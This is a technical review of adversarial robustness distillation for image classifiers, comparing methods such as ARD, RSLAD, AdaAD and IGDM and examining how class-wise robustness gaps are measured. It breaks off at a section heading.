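The student with 5.46% robust accuracy is also 8 points more accurate than its teacher on clean images, although its loss contained no hard labels. This is probably because the teacher had nearly memorized its training images. Its soft labels on them would then be close to hard labels, and copying them would have much the same effect as ordinary training.

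In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao and colleagues report an ImageNet experiment in which distillation failed to transfer robustness. The teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the student a ResNet-18. They set the temperature to 1 and weighted the hard-label and soft-label loss terms at 0.5 each. Under a 40-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.003 (about 0.8/255), the teacher kept 59.4% accuracy. The student kept 1.5%, no better than the 2.0% for a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher.

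The weight on the hard labels explains much of the disagreement. Goldblum and colleagues varied it for the ResNet-18 teacher and MobileNet-V2 student:

| Weight on hard labels (1 − α) | PGD-20 | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.21 | 76.86 |
| 1% | 28.36 | 82.93 |
| 5% | 9.65 | 91.58 |
| 50% | 2.73 | 92.14 |

Giving the hard labels 1% of the weight reduced the student's robust accuracy by a quarter. At the equal weights that Shao and colleagues used, the student had hardly any left. Both groups distilled a MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10 from a TRADES-trained WideResNet with a clean accuracy of 84.92%, probably the same published network, which allows a more direct comparison. The student had 21.69% robust accuracy without hard labels and 5.97% with equal weights. Temperature matters far less. At α = 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 increased the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 teacher's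 student only from 35.44% to 38.65%.

The loss weights don't explain everything. The CIFAR-100 student in the first table was trained without hard labels and still failed, and neither group reports an ImageNet student trained that way. Clean-image distillation seems to need a suitable teacher and an easy dataset as well as α = 1. It also needs varied images, since robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 32.05% when Goldblum and colleagues left out the flips and crops. Each extra version of an image adds a point where the student is trained to match the teacher, but their outputs can still differ between those points.

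### Matching the teacher's gradients

Suppose the teacher's logit for cat exceeds its logit for dog by 2 on a clean image, and the worst perturbation lowers this lead by 0.1 for each step of pixel value. After 8 steps the lead is 1.2, so the teacher still predicts cat. A student can match both logits exactly on the clean image, with zero distillation loss, while its own lead falls by 0.5 per step. After 8 steps the student's lead is −2, and it predicts dog.

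Shao and colleagues therefore made the slope part of the target. Their method is called knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment, or KDIGA. Writing S(x) and T(x) for the student's and the teacher's probabilities, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x), y\big) + \lambda_2\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^{\tau}(x), T^{\tau}(x)\big) + \lambda_3\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y)\big\|_2$$

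The first two terms of KDIGA's loss are those of ordinary distillation. The third is the distance between the student's and teacher's input gradients, which a PGD attack would follow from the clean image. KDIGA needs no attack during training, but it requires differentiating through a gradient, which takes more compute than an ordinary training step.

Shao and colleagues prove that the student is at least as robust as its teacher if the loss is exactly zero on every image and the networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher's answer is guaranteed not to change. Zero loss is a very strong assumption because the loss includes the cross-entropy, which can only be zero if the student and the teacher both give the correct class a probability of 1. Both input gradients are then zero too, for the same reason as in defensive distillation, and matching them adds nothing. Trained networks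 don't reach this limit, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

On ImageNet, KDIGA raised the ResNet-18 student's accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 37.5% at a budget of 0.003, while clean accuracy fell from 66.3% to 54.2%. Under AutoAttack, the student's accuracy was 31.9% and the teacher's was 42.5%. At a budget of 0.01, these fell to 3.9% and 30.0%. One would expect the gap to widen with the budget, because KDIGA matches the teacher's slope at a single point, and the match becomes less informative further from that point.

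The method also works across architectures. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer to match the ResNet-50's gradients, which raised the transformer's AutoAttack accuracy at 0.003 from 6.0% to 32.6% without reducing clean accuracy. A ResNet-18 distilled from the original, barely robust transformer reached 25.0%. The student can't have inherited robustness that its teacher lacked, so the gradient term probably also penalizes large gradients in general.

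On CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, KDIGA nearly tripled the MobileNet-V2 student's accuracy under PGD-20, from 5.97% to 17.81%. The teacher's accuracy was still far higher, at 56.68%, and students that train on adversarial images get much closer to it.

### Five losses that use adversarial images

Like adversarial training, adversarial distillation has two stages, an attack (usually ten PGD steps) and an update of the student, but the attack can maximize a different loss from the one the update reduces. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes several methods in this form, and the table below adds two later ones. KL(S(x′), T(x)) is the divergence between the student's probabilities on the perturbed image and the teacher's on the clean image. The table leaves out temperatures and the weights between the two columns of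 losses.

| Method | The attack maximizes | Loss on the clean image | Loss on the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | CE(S(x′), y) | CE(S(x), y) | KL(S(x′), T(x)) |
| IAD | CE(S(x′), y) | none | w KL(S(x′), T(x)) + (1 − w) KL(S(x′), S(x)) |
| RSLAD | KL(S(x′), T(x)) | KL(S(x), T(x)) | KL(S(x′), T(x)) |
| AdaAD | KL(S(x′), T(x′)) | KL(S(x), T(x)), usually with weight 0 | KL(S(x′), T(x′)) |
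| MTARD | a loss of the student | distance from a clean teacher | distance from a robust teacher |

### ARD: the teacher's clean output as the answer

ARD uses the same attack as ordinary adversarial training, but trains the student to match the teacher's output on the clean image. The teacher never processes a perturbed image, so the trainer can compute and store its outputs in advance.

With the same WideResNet teacher on CIFAR-100, Goldblum and colleagues used ARD to raise the MobileNet-V2 student's accuracy under PGD-20 to 27.64%, from 1.30% with clean-image distillation. The teacher's accuracy was 28.36%. Hard labels also reduce robustness less with ARD. On CIFAR-10, giving them some weight by lowering α from 1 to 0.95 reduced robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.28% and raised clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.70%.

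Most of the student's robustness comes from the adversarial images, not from the teacher. Adversarial training without a teacher gave a MobileNet-V2 46.90% robust accuracy. ARD raised this to 50.22% with a robust ResNet-18 as teacher, but lowered it to 44.61% with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18.

Goldblum and colleagues also tried to shorten training. Their method, Fast-ARD, uses each batch several times in a row and computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in the same backward pass. It took about 5 hours, as long as clean-image distillation. With the TRADES-trained WideResNet as teacher, it gave 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 21.69% for clean-image distillation.

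In an appendix, Goldblum and colleagues list changes to the loss that they tried and rejected. Adding a soft-label term on clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply lowered robust accuracy. Replacing the cross-entropy in the attack with a KL divergence lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Using the teacher's output on the perturbed image as the target lowered both clean and robust accuracy. RSLAD later adopted the first two changes and AdaAD the last, and the papers introducing these methods both reported gains. Goldblum and colleagues appear to have tested each change separately and generally used a temperature of 30, whereas RSLAD combines its changes at a temperature of 1. This may explain the different results, but nobody has isolated the cause.

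Shao and colleagues found that ARD trained very slowly on ImageNet, and they could not get it to converge. ARD also trains the student to copy the teacher's clean output even when that output is wrong.

### IAD: less weight on an unreliable teacher

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, looked at how well the teacher classifies adversarial images built against the student. The teacher's accuracy on these images falls as training goes on. The teacher learned to resist perturbations built against its own weights, and the student's perturbations become harder to resist as the student improves.

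Zhu and colleagues divide the training images into three groups. If the teacher classifies both the clean and the perturbed image correctly, the student should follow it. If the teacher is right only on the clean image, the student should follow it in part. If the teacher is wrong on both, the student should rely on its own output on the clean image. The remaining combination, in which the teacher is wrong on the clean image and right on the perturbed one, is probably rare. They argue that it cannot occur because an attack only makes predictions worse, but the attack targets the student, so a perturbation could by chance correct the teacher's error.

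Introspective adversarial distillation, or IAD, replaces the three groups with a continuous weight. In the version that Zi and colleagues give, w is the teacher's probability for the correct class on the perturbed image, raised to a power β. With β = 1, a teacher that gives the correct class 0.9 gets 90% of the weight, and one that gives it 0.2 gets 20%. The rest goes to a term that pulls the student's output on the perturbed image towards its own output on the clean image, just as in TRADES. (In Zhu and colleagues' own version for ARD, the teacher's term keeps its full weight and the student's term comes on top.)

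The weakness of the argument is that ARD's target is the teacher's output on the clean image, which is still correct if the teacher fails on the perturbed image. The failure is at most an indirect sign that the image is difficult. Consistent with this objection, the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack when Zi and colleagues reran them on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 student reached 49.10% with IAD and 49.19% with ARD, and the MobileNet-V2 student reached 48.40% with IAD and 48.34% with ARD. However, Zhu and colleagues had designed IAD for teachers and students of the same architecture, and Zi and colleagues used a larger teacher.

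### RSLAD: soft labels everywhere

Zi and colleagues compared existing methods and concluded that the more robust ones had replaced hard labels with the soft outputs of a robust network. In TRADES, the network being trained is its own teacher, while ARD uses a larger network as the teacher. Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD) removes the remaining hard labels from both the attack and the loss on clean examples.

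The hard label in ARD's clean term can work against robustness. Suppose a robust teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct class, cat, for an image of a cat. With α below 1, ARD trains the student towards 1.0 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, so the loss is lowest when a tiny perturbation lowers the student's probability for cat by 0.4. RSLAD avoids this conflict by using 0.6 as the target for both images.

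With a WideResNet teacher that had 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student that reached 51.49%, more than 2 points above ARD and IAD. However, they trained RSLAD for 300 epochs and ARD for its original 200. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) makes a similar comparison on four datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where RSLAD also had 100 extra epochs, the ResNet-18 students did 1 to 3 points better with RSLAD than with ARD. On the other two datasets, all the methods trained for equally long, and RSLAD reached 48.41% against ARD's 48.24% on SVHN and 17.65% against 19.48% on Tiny-ImageNet. The datasets differ in other ways too, but part of RSLAD's advantage may come from longer training.

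RSLAD removes the hard labels from its loss, so if the teacher misclassifies a training image, every term of the loss trains the student to repeat the error.

### AdaAD: the teacher inside the attack

RSLAD uses the same target wherever the attack moves the image, although a real teacher's output changes somewhat within the perturbation budget. Adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), introduced by Huang and colleagues in 2023, recomputes the teacher's output at every step of the attack. The attack searches for the perturbed image on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ most, and the student then learns to match the teacher's output on that image.

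This gives a more exact copy of the teacher, but the attack is no longer optimized to cause student mistakes. If a perturbation fools both networks in the same way, their outputs match, so the divergence is zero and the student learns nothing from it. The student can therefore inherit the teacher's weak points.

AdaAD is also slow to train, because the large teacher must run in all ten attack steps. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-28-10 as teacher. AdaAD took 10.62 minutes per epoch and 4.7 gigabytes of memory, and the student reached 28.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they replaced its attack with ordinary PGD on the student alone, each epoch took 2.26 minutes and accuracy fell to 25.62%. Running the teacher in the attack accounts for most of AdaAD's training time, but without it AdaAD no longer outperforms RSLAD.

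The loss can also include a term for clean images. In Lee and colleagues' tests, giving this term three quarters of the weight raised clean accuracy from 64.43% to 66.48% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 25.51%. The published implementation leaves the term out.

### More than one teacher

All of these methods use a single robust teacher, and robust teachers are less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. MTARD uses a clean teacher alongside an adversarially trained one to improve both accuracy and robustness, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*. The student matches the clean teacher on clean images and the robust teacher on perturbed ones.

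MTARD may bring back the conflict that RSLAD removed. An ordinary network is usually very confident on its training images, so its soft labels are close to hard labels. The student then has to make a very confident prediction on the clean image but a less confident one on the nearly identical adversarial image. MTARD's performance therefore depends on the balance between the two teachers, and the wrong balance could reduce robustness as much as a poor choice of α does in ARD.

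In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025) trained copies of one convolutional network against different attacks (FGSM, two FGSM variants and PGD) to serve as teachers. The student is trained only on clean images, to match a weighted combination of the teachers' outputs. For each image, the weights depend on the cosine similarity between the student's logits and each teacher's.

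Ullah and colleagues intend these weights to favour the teachers that predict best, but similarity to the student is a doubtful measure of how well a teacher predicts. Early in training the student's logits are nearly arbitrary, and a teacher that makes the same mistake as the student gets a high weight. Ullah and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. Clean-image distillation worked much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so good results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are easier, would not show that the method works on colour photographs.

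### Average accuracy under one protocol

Papers on these methods use different teachers, training lengths and ways of choosing the final network, so their results are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues ran several methods with the same teachers, the same two students and the same rule for choosing the final network. Their comparison leaves out ARD, IAD and MTARD but includes Fair-ARD, a variant that gives some classes more weight. (On CIFAR-100, they applied that weighting to RSLAD.) The table gives average clean accuracy and average accuracy under AutoAttack:

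| Student and dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES | RSLAD | AdaAD | Fair-ARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.03 / 46.44 | 81.45 / 48.17 | 82.94 / 51.25 | 84.73 / 50.91 | 83.81 / 47.97 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 82.30 / 44.38 | 79.37 / 46.25 | 82.96 / 50.67 | 83.72 / 48.81 | 82.44 / 46.62 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.18 / 21.78 | 55.33 / 23.55 | 57.88 / 26.46 | 58.17 / 26.60 | 57.19 / 26.15 |
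| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-100 | 56.70 / 24.36 | 57.10 / 24.39 | 58.71 / 26.32 | 54.59 / 23.80 | 58.97 / 25.79 |

The best distilled student beats TRADES by 1.9 to 4.4 points of robust accuracy and is also more accurate on clean images in all four settings. This is the most useful result in the table, because with TRADES, improving one kind of accuracy normally lowers the other. The students' robust accuracy is also fairly close to that of their teachers. Zi and colleagues used the same teachers and measured their accuracy under AutoAttack at 53.08% on CIFAR-10 and 30.03% on CIFAR-100.

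The order of RSLAD and AdaAD is much less certain. Their ResNet-18 students differ by 0.34 and 0.14 points. When Lee and colleagues repeated two of the AdaAD paper's experiments with the same teachers and student, their AutoAttack accuracy was 1.1 points higher than the published figure both times. Differences well below a point are therefore too small to support a ranking.

AdaAD's poor result for MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-100 looks more reliable. AdaAD scored 2.5 points below RSLAD and even below TRADES. Lee and colleagues used a different teacher and also found AdaAD 2.4 points below RSLAD for this student. MobileNet-V2 may be too small to copy a teacher's changing output on a hundred classes. On CIFAR-10, however, Zhao and colleagues found RSLAD 1.9 points ahead, while Lee and colleagues found AdaAD 0.9 points ahead.

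The results in the table also depend on how the final network was chosen. Zhao and colleagues took the mean of each network's average robust accuracy and its robust accuracy on the weakest class (the weakest tenth of classes on CIFAR-100), and picked the network with the highest mean. Choosing by average robust accuracy alone might have given slightly higher averages.

### IGDM: matching how the output changes

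KDIGA matched the teacher's gradients directly. Lee and colleagues found an indirect way to do so that combines well with adversarial distillation. They start from the observation that a robust network is almost linear over short distances, so for a perturbation δ

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^{T}\delta, \qquad f(x-\delta) \approx f(x) - \nabla f(x)^{T}\delta$$

Subtracting one from the other removes f(x) and leaves twice the slope in the direction of δ. Student and teacher therefore have similar slopes in that direction if these differences agree. The indirect gradient distillation module, or IGDM, adds this condition to the loss of an existing method:

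$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IGDM}} = D\big(f_S(x+\delta) - f_S(x-\delta),\; f_T(x+\delta) - f_T(x-\delta)\big)$$

D measures distance, and δ is the perturbation that the method's own attack has already found. In the earlier example, the teacher's lead for cat was 2 and fell by 0.1 per step. That lead is 1.2 at x + δ and 2.8 at x − δ, a difference of −1.6. The student's lead at the same points is −2 and 6, a difference of −8. The clean outputs agree, but IGDM penalizes the gap between −1.6 and −8. IGDM needs only a few extra passes through the networks and doesn't compute the gradient of a gradient.

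Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation misses between 1.2% and 1.6% of the output for three robust teachers under random noise of up to 8/255. The error grows from epoch to epoch in ordinary training but stays small in adversarial training and distillation.

The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 student before and after adding IGDM. The teachers had 56.94% on CIFAR-10 and 38.83% on CIFAR-100.

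| Method | CIFAR-10, without IGDM | CIFAR-10, with IGDM | CIFAR-100, without IGDM | CIFAR-100, with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.49 | 50.20 | 24.77 | 28.79 |
| IAD | 50.09 | 51.09 | 25.15 | 27.76 |
| RSLAD | 52.13 | 53.10 | 26.76 | 29.78 |
| AdaAD | 52.79 | 54.02 | 28.06 | 30.32 |

Clean accuracy did not fall in any of the eight cases. The gains are about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-100.

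Two control experiments, both with ARD on CIFAR-100, help explain the gains. In one, Lee and colleagues tested whether IGDM works simply by making the student's output flatter, as TRADES does. They replaced the teacher's difference with zero, which removes the information about the teacher's slope. The student then reached at most 25.98%, compared with 28.79% for the full method, so most of the gain depends on that information.

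They also matched the gradients directly, as KDIGA does, at thirteen different weights. The best result was 25.33%, barely above plain ARD. Small weights did not align the gradients, and large ones disrupted training so much that clean accuracy fell to 43.22%. Shao and colleagues had found larger gains from adding KDIGA to ARD, from 20.73% to as much as 27.50% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. But they gave hard labels half the weight, which left ARD far weaker than usual. They also found that ARD alone brings the student's gradients about as close to the teacher's as KDIGA does. Direct matching probably helps most when the student is not very robust to begin with.

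IGDM can also replace the time-consuming part of AdaAD. On CIFAR-100, AdaAD's outer loss combined with IGDM and an ordinary PGD attack on the student gave 29.34% at 3.36 minutes per epoch, compared with 28.06% at 10.62 minutes for the original AdaAD.

Lee and colleagues tuned IGDM's weight separately for each combination of method, teacher, student and dataset, but kept the other methods' settings from the original papers. This favours IGDM, although probably not by much, because with ARD on CIFAR-100, every weight they tried from 20 to 300 gave between 27.85% and 28.79%.

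The other reason is that the FGSM and PGD accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 differ by exactly 4.00 points in 22 of the 30 pairs. Separate measurements on 10,000 images would hardly ever produce this pattern, and the CIFAR-10 results don't show it. It doesn't directly affect the AutoAttack figures above, but the larger gains on CIFAR-100 need confirmation from another group.

Even with IGDM, the AdaAD student remains 2.9 points below its teacher on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points below on CIFAR-100. The 2026 method of Li, Liu and colleagues, described in the first section, leaves a gap of 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, but its teacher is less robust, and its student reaches 52.46%, compared with 54.02% for AdaAD with IGDM. Only a test that gives both methods the same teacher could show which objective is better.

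## How differences between classes are measured

The comparisons of training objectives so far use averages over all classes. A student with an average robust accuracy of 50% may have 50% in every class, or 90% in half of them and 10% in the rest. Researchers call evenness across classes robust fairness, although the term does not refer to fairness between groups of people. They measure it in several ways, and two measures can rank the same pair of students in opposite orders.

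### Four measures

Let a_k be the robust accuracy on the test images of class k, under one attack at one budget, and let ā be the mean over all K classes. The four common measures are:

$$\text{worst class} = \min_k a_k \qquad\qquad \text{worst 10\%} = \frac{10}{K}\sum_{k\in W} a_k$$

$$\text{gap} = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k \qquad\qquad \mathrm{NSD} = \frac{1}{\bar a}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(a_k-\bar a)^2}$$

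W is the set of the K/10 classes with the lowest accuracy, so on CIFAR-100 it has ten members. NSD, the normalized standard deviation, is the spread of the class accuracies relative to their mean, and a lower value means a more even classifier. Here are two made-up classifiers with five classes each:

| | Class accuracies | Mean | Worst class | Gap | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.14 |
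| B | 20, 50, 60, 65, 65 | 52 | 20 | 45 | 0.33 |

For A, the average squared distance from the mean is 50, so the standard deviation is √50 ≈ 7.1. Dividing this by the mean, also 50, gives 0.14. B has the better average, but its weakest class is half as robust as A's, and A is more even by all three measures.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the single weakest class is not very informative because it is usually close to zero. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 28% and a worst-class accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 51% and 23% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the weakest tenth of classes is slightly more useful for comparing methods. Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 students of Zhao and colleagues reach 3.7% on this measure with RSLAD and 4.2% with AdaAD, with overall averages above 26% for both.

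### When the measures disagree

The normalized standard deviation (NSD), which is the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their mean, can fall even when the weakest class does not improve. Suppose a classifier has class accuracies of 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and a new training method changes them to 20%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 70%. The standard deviation is 20 points in both cases, but the mean rises from 50% to 60%, so NSD falls from 0.40 to 0.33 while the worst class stays at 20%.

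In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had a normalized standard deviation (NSD) of 0.350 and a worst-class accuracy of 25.9%. The RSLAD student had a better NSD, 0.304, but a worst-class accuracy of 25.5%. Multiplying each NSD by the model's mean accuracy gives standard deviations of 16.9 and 15.6 points, so a little under half of the improvement in NSD comes from the student's higher mean. The rest comes from a narrower spread among the classes other than the worst.

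A method can also make robustness more even between classes by making the strong classes less robust. Li and Liu (2023) criticised plain variance between classes for this reason in *WAT*, which compared several ways of giving weak classes more weight in adversarial training. The table shows three of their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under a C&W attack, with NSD values calculated from the variances.

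| | Average | Worst class | Variance | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.38 | 24.1 | 0.0269 | 0.33 |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 41.60 | 31.3 | 0.0027 | 0.12 |
| WAT | 47.57 | 33.3 | 0.0147 | 0.25 |

WAT beats cost-sensitive learning on the average and the worst class, yet variance and NSD both rank it lower. NSD's division by the mean reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. In the extreme case, a network without any defence has 0% accuracy in every class under PGD, so its gap is zero and its NSD is undefined.

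Li and Liu propose a combined measure, ρ, which compares a method with a baseline. It is the relative gain in the worst class minus the relative loss in the average:

$$\rho = \frac{w' - w}{w} - \frac{\bar a - \bar a'}{\bar a}$$

Here w and ā are the baseline's worst-class and average accuracy, and the primes mark the new method. WAT scores 0.326 and cost-sensitive learning 0.124, which is the order one would want. But the first fraction becomes unstable when w is tiny. On CIFAR-100, one reweighting method raised worst-class accuracy under C&W from 1% to 2%, one more image out of 100, and scored 0.900 although its average accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Under AutoAttack, the same network's worst-class accuracy was 1%, equal to the baseline's, and ρ was −0.105.

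Worst-class and average robustness are harder to misread when reported separately than when combined into any single figure. NSD is a useful addition because it reflects all the classes.

### Sampling error and variation between runs

A class accuracy a measured on n test images has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For a class with 20% accuracy, this gives the 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on CIFAR-100 mentioned in the first section. The weakest tenth of CIFAR-100 contains ten classes, or 1,000 images, so its accuracy has roughly the same standard error as that of a single CIFAR-10 class.

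The lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low, and pooling the weakest classes doesn't remove this bias. If a student had a true robust accuracy of exactly 25% on each of the hundred CIFAR-100 classes, the lowest measured class would average about 15% by chance alone, and the weakest tenth about 18%. The bias is much smaller on CIFAR-10. If its ten classes, with 1,000 images each, all had a true accuracy of 50%, the lowest would measure about 47.6%. The bias almost disappears if one class is far below the others. It grows as a method brings the classes closer together, so the worst-class figure slightly understates the success of such a method.

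NSD is less sensitive to sampling noise. The RSLAD student's class accuracies on CIFAR-100 have a standard deviation of nearly 19 points. Sampling noise of about 4 points per class raises that by only about 2%, because their variances add rather than their standard deviations.

Robust accuracy also varies between training runs. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 from three random seeds. They averaged the results over the last five epochs of each run because class accuracies vary more than the mean. Average robust accuracy was 49.80 ± 0.18 and worst-class robust accuracy was 21.31 ± 1.19. All three runs used the same test images, so this spread comes from training and adds to the sampling error. A difference of 2 or 3 points in the worst class between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

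Many published differences are smaller than that. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, AdaAD's worst-class accuracy is 0.8 points higher than RSLAD's under PGD and 0.8 points lower under AutoAttack. The worst class may differ between the two attacks, and a table that gives only the minimum doesn't show this. NSD also depends on the attack. For Zhao and colleagues' TRADES network, it is 0.113 on clean images, 0.267 under FGSM and 0.350 under AutoAttack, so values from papers that use different attacks are not comparable.

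### Which checkpoint the paper reports

Training produces a new version of the network, called a checkpoint, after every epoch, and researchers must choose which one to report. The choice has little effect on average robust accuracy but a large effect on worst-class robust accuracy. Zhao and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest mean of the two, a rule they took from *Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training* by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023).

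Zhao and colleagues, citing Wei and colleagues, justify selecting checkpoints by the mean of average and worst-class robust accuracy on the grounds that worst-class accuracy fluctuates significantly while the average converges. Suppose a network has 53% average and 24% worst-class robust accuracy at one checkpoint, and 52% and 28% two epochs later. Selecting by the average alone would favour the earlier checkpoint, while selecting by the mean of the two figures would favour the later one, whose worst-class accuracy is 4 points higher.

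Part of the difference between checkpoints may be a real change in the network, and the rest is luck with particular images. If researchers use the test set to choose a checkpoint, they select partly for luck on those images and overstate the checkpoint's robustness. The overstatement is largest for methods whose worst class fluctuates most, and for long runs, which offer more checkpoints to choose from. Researchers who study mislabelled training data face the same problem. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats the best test accuracy over all epochs as an upper bound and also reports the test accuracy at the epoch that did best on separate validation images.

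Papers on robust fairness vary in how clearly they report which images were used to choose the final checkpoint. Li and Liu's algorithm picks the final network by its loss on separate validation images. Zhao and colleagues state their selection rule but not which images they applied it to. The instructions for Wei and colleagues' published code include splitting off a validation set before training. These details don't settle whether the worst-class figures from Zhao's or Wei's group come from checkpoints chosen on test images. Because Zhao and colleagues used the same rule for every method, their comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than their absolute figures.

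A small validation set doesn't fully solve the problem. Holding out 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, for example, would give 100 images per class and a standard error of 4 points for a class with 20% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same share would give ten images per class. Lee, Lee and colleagues avoid choosing a single epoch by averaging over the last epochs.

For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, Li and Liu report a worst-class accuracy of 21.7% under AutoAttack, and Lee, Lee and colleagues report 21.31% under a related attack. Zhao and colleagues report 25.9%, although their average accuracy is the lowest of the three. Their selection rule is a likely cause of this difference, but training settings also vary between the papers.

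### GF-Score: a measurement without attacks

All the measures above require an attack on every test image. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, propose a way to compare classes without one. They start from the GREAT Score, an earlier measure that gives each image a score based on the network's confidence:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big(p_y - \max_{j\ne y} p_j,\; 0\Big)$$

Here p_y is the network's output for the correct class, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the output is 0.7 for the correct class and 0.2 for the next highest class, g is 0.63. If the network's prediction is wrong, g is 0, and its maximum is about 1.25. Shah and colleagues interpret g as a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the prediction. They measure the perturbation by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

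The score of a class, Ω_k, is the mean of g over that class's images. Shah and colleagues then report the lowest class score, the gap between the highest and the lowest, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\Omega_i-\Omega_j|}{2K^2\,\bar\Omega}$$

Like NSD, the Gini coefficient is zero when all classes are equal and is relative to the mean. It would be 0.08 for classifier A above and 0.16 for classifier B.

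One study scored 22 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dog in the other four, probably because the two look alike. Automobile was the strongest class in ten of the 17. Since the models were trained with many different methods, the pattern seems to come more from the data than from any one method.

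Shah and colleagues also found that models with higher scores tend to have wider gaps between classes, and they interpret this as a tension between robustness and fairness. Four of the CIFAR-10 models show why that conclusion depends on the measure:

| Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Score | Weakest class | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin-WRN-ext | 78.79 | 0.526 | 0.335 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
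| Augustin2020 | 72.91 | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Gowal2020 | 74.50 | 0.111 | 0.046 | 0.121 | 0.192 |
| Wu2020 | 73.66 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

The gap between classes is necessarily small when all the scores are close to zero. Wu2020 has the smallest gap of all 17 models, and Shah and colleagues describe it as the fairest, but its strongest classes score only 0.158, less than half the score of Augustin-WRN-ext's weakest class. The Gini coefficient adjusts for low scores and ranks the models in the opposite order, with the high-scoring models more equal. Among the five ImageNet models, the gap also widens slightly as robustness increases, while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.454 to 0.299.

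The table also shows that the score partly measures confidence. Augustin2020 scores more than four times as high as Gowal2020, although it is less accurate under attack. Dividing all the logits by a constant, the temperature, changes the score but not the predictions, so it can't change any image's distance from the decision boundary. At a low enough temperature, even an undefended network would score close to 1.25 on every image it classifies correctly. The score therefore can't be a guarantee for individual images at every temperature.

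Shah and colleagues choose the temperature that makes the scores agree best with the models' clean accuracies. On CIFAR-10, this raises the rank correlation with the leaderboard from 0.662 to 0.871. This choice assumes that more robust models are also more accurate on clean images, but giving robustness more weight in TRADES makes models more robust and less accurate on clean images.

With 1,000 samples per class, Shah and colleagues can guarantee their estimate of the gap between classes only to within about 0.14, which is more than the entire gap for three of their models. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual sampling error is probably much smaller. The samples come from a generative model, so the scores also depend on how closely its images resemble real ones.

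The GF-Score work has two further limitations for studying distilled students. The score can never certify an image at the perturbation budget that most of this literature uses, because moving every value of a 32×32 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, which is above the highest possible score. Shah and colleagues also chose their models from a leaderboard, not for being distilled, so their results don't show whether robustness is more or less even across a student's classes than across its teacher's.

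## How distillation changes the gap between classes

Whether distillation makes robustness more or less even across classes depends on what the student is compared with. Measured by NSD, a small student's robustness is usually less even than its teacher's. Comparing the student with a same-sized network trained without a teacher is more informative, because adversarial training produces weak classes even without distillation. On CIFAR-10, the best distilled students have higher average robustness than such networks, but their weakest class is about equally robust.

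### Why adversarial training favours some classes

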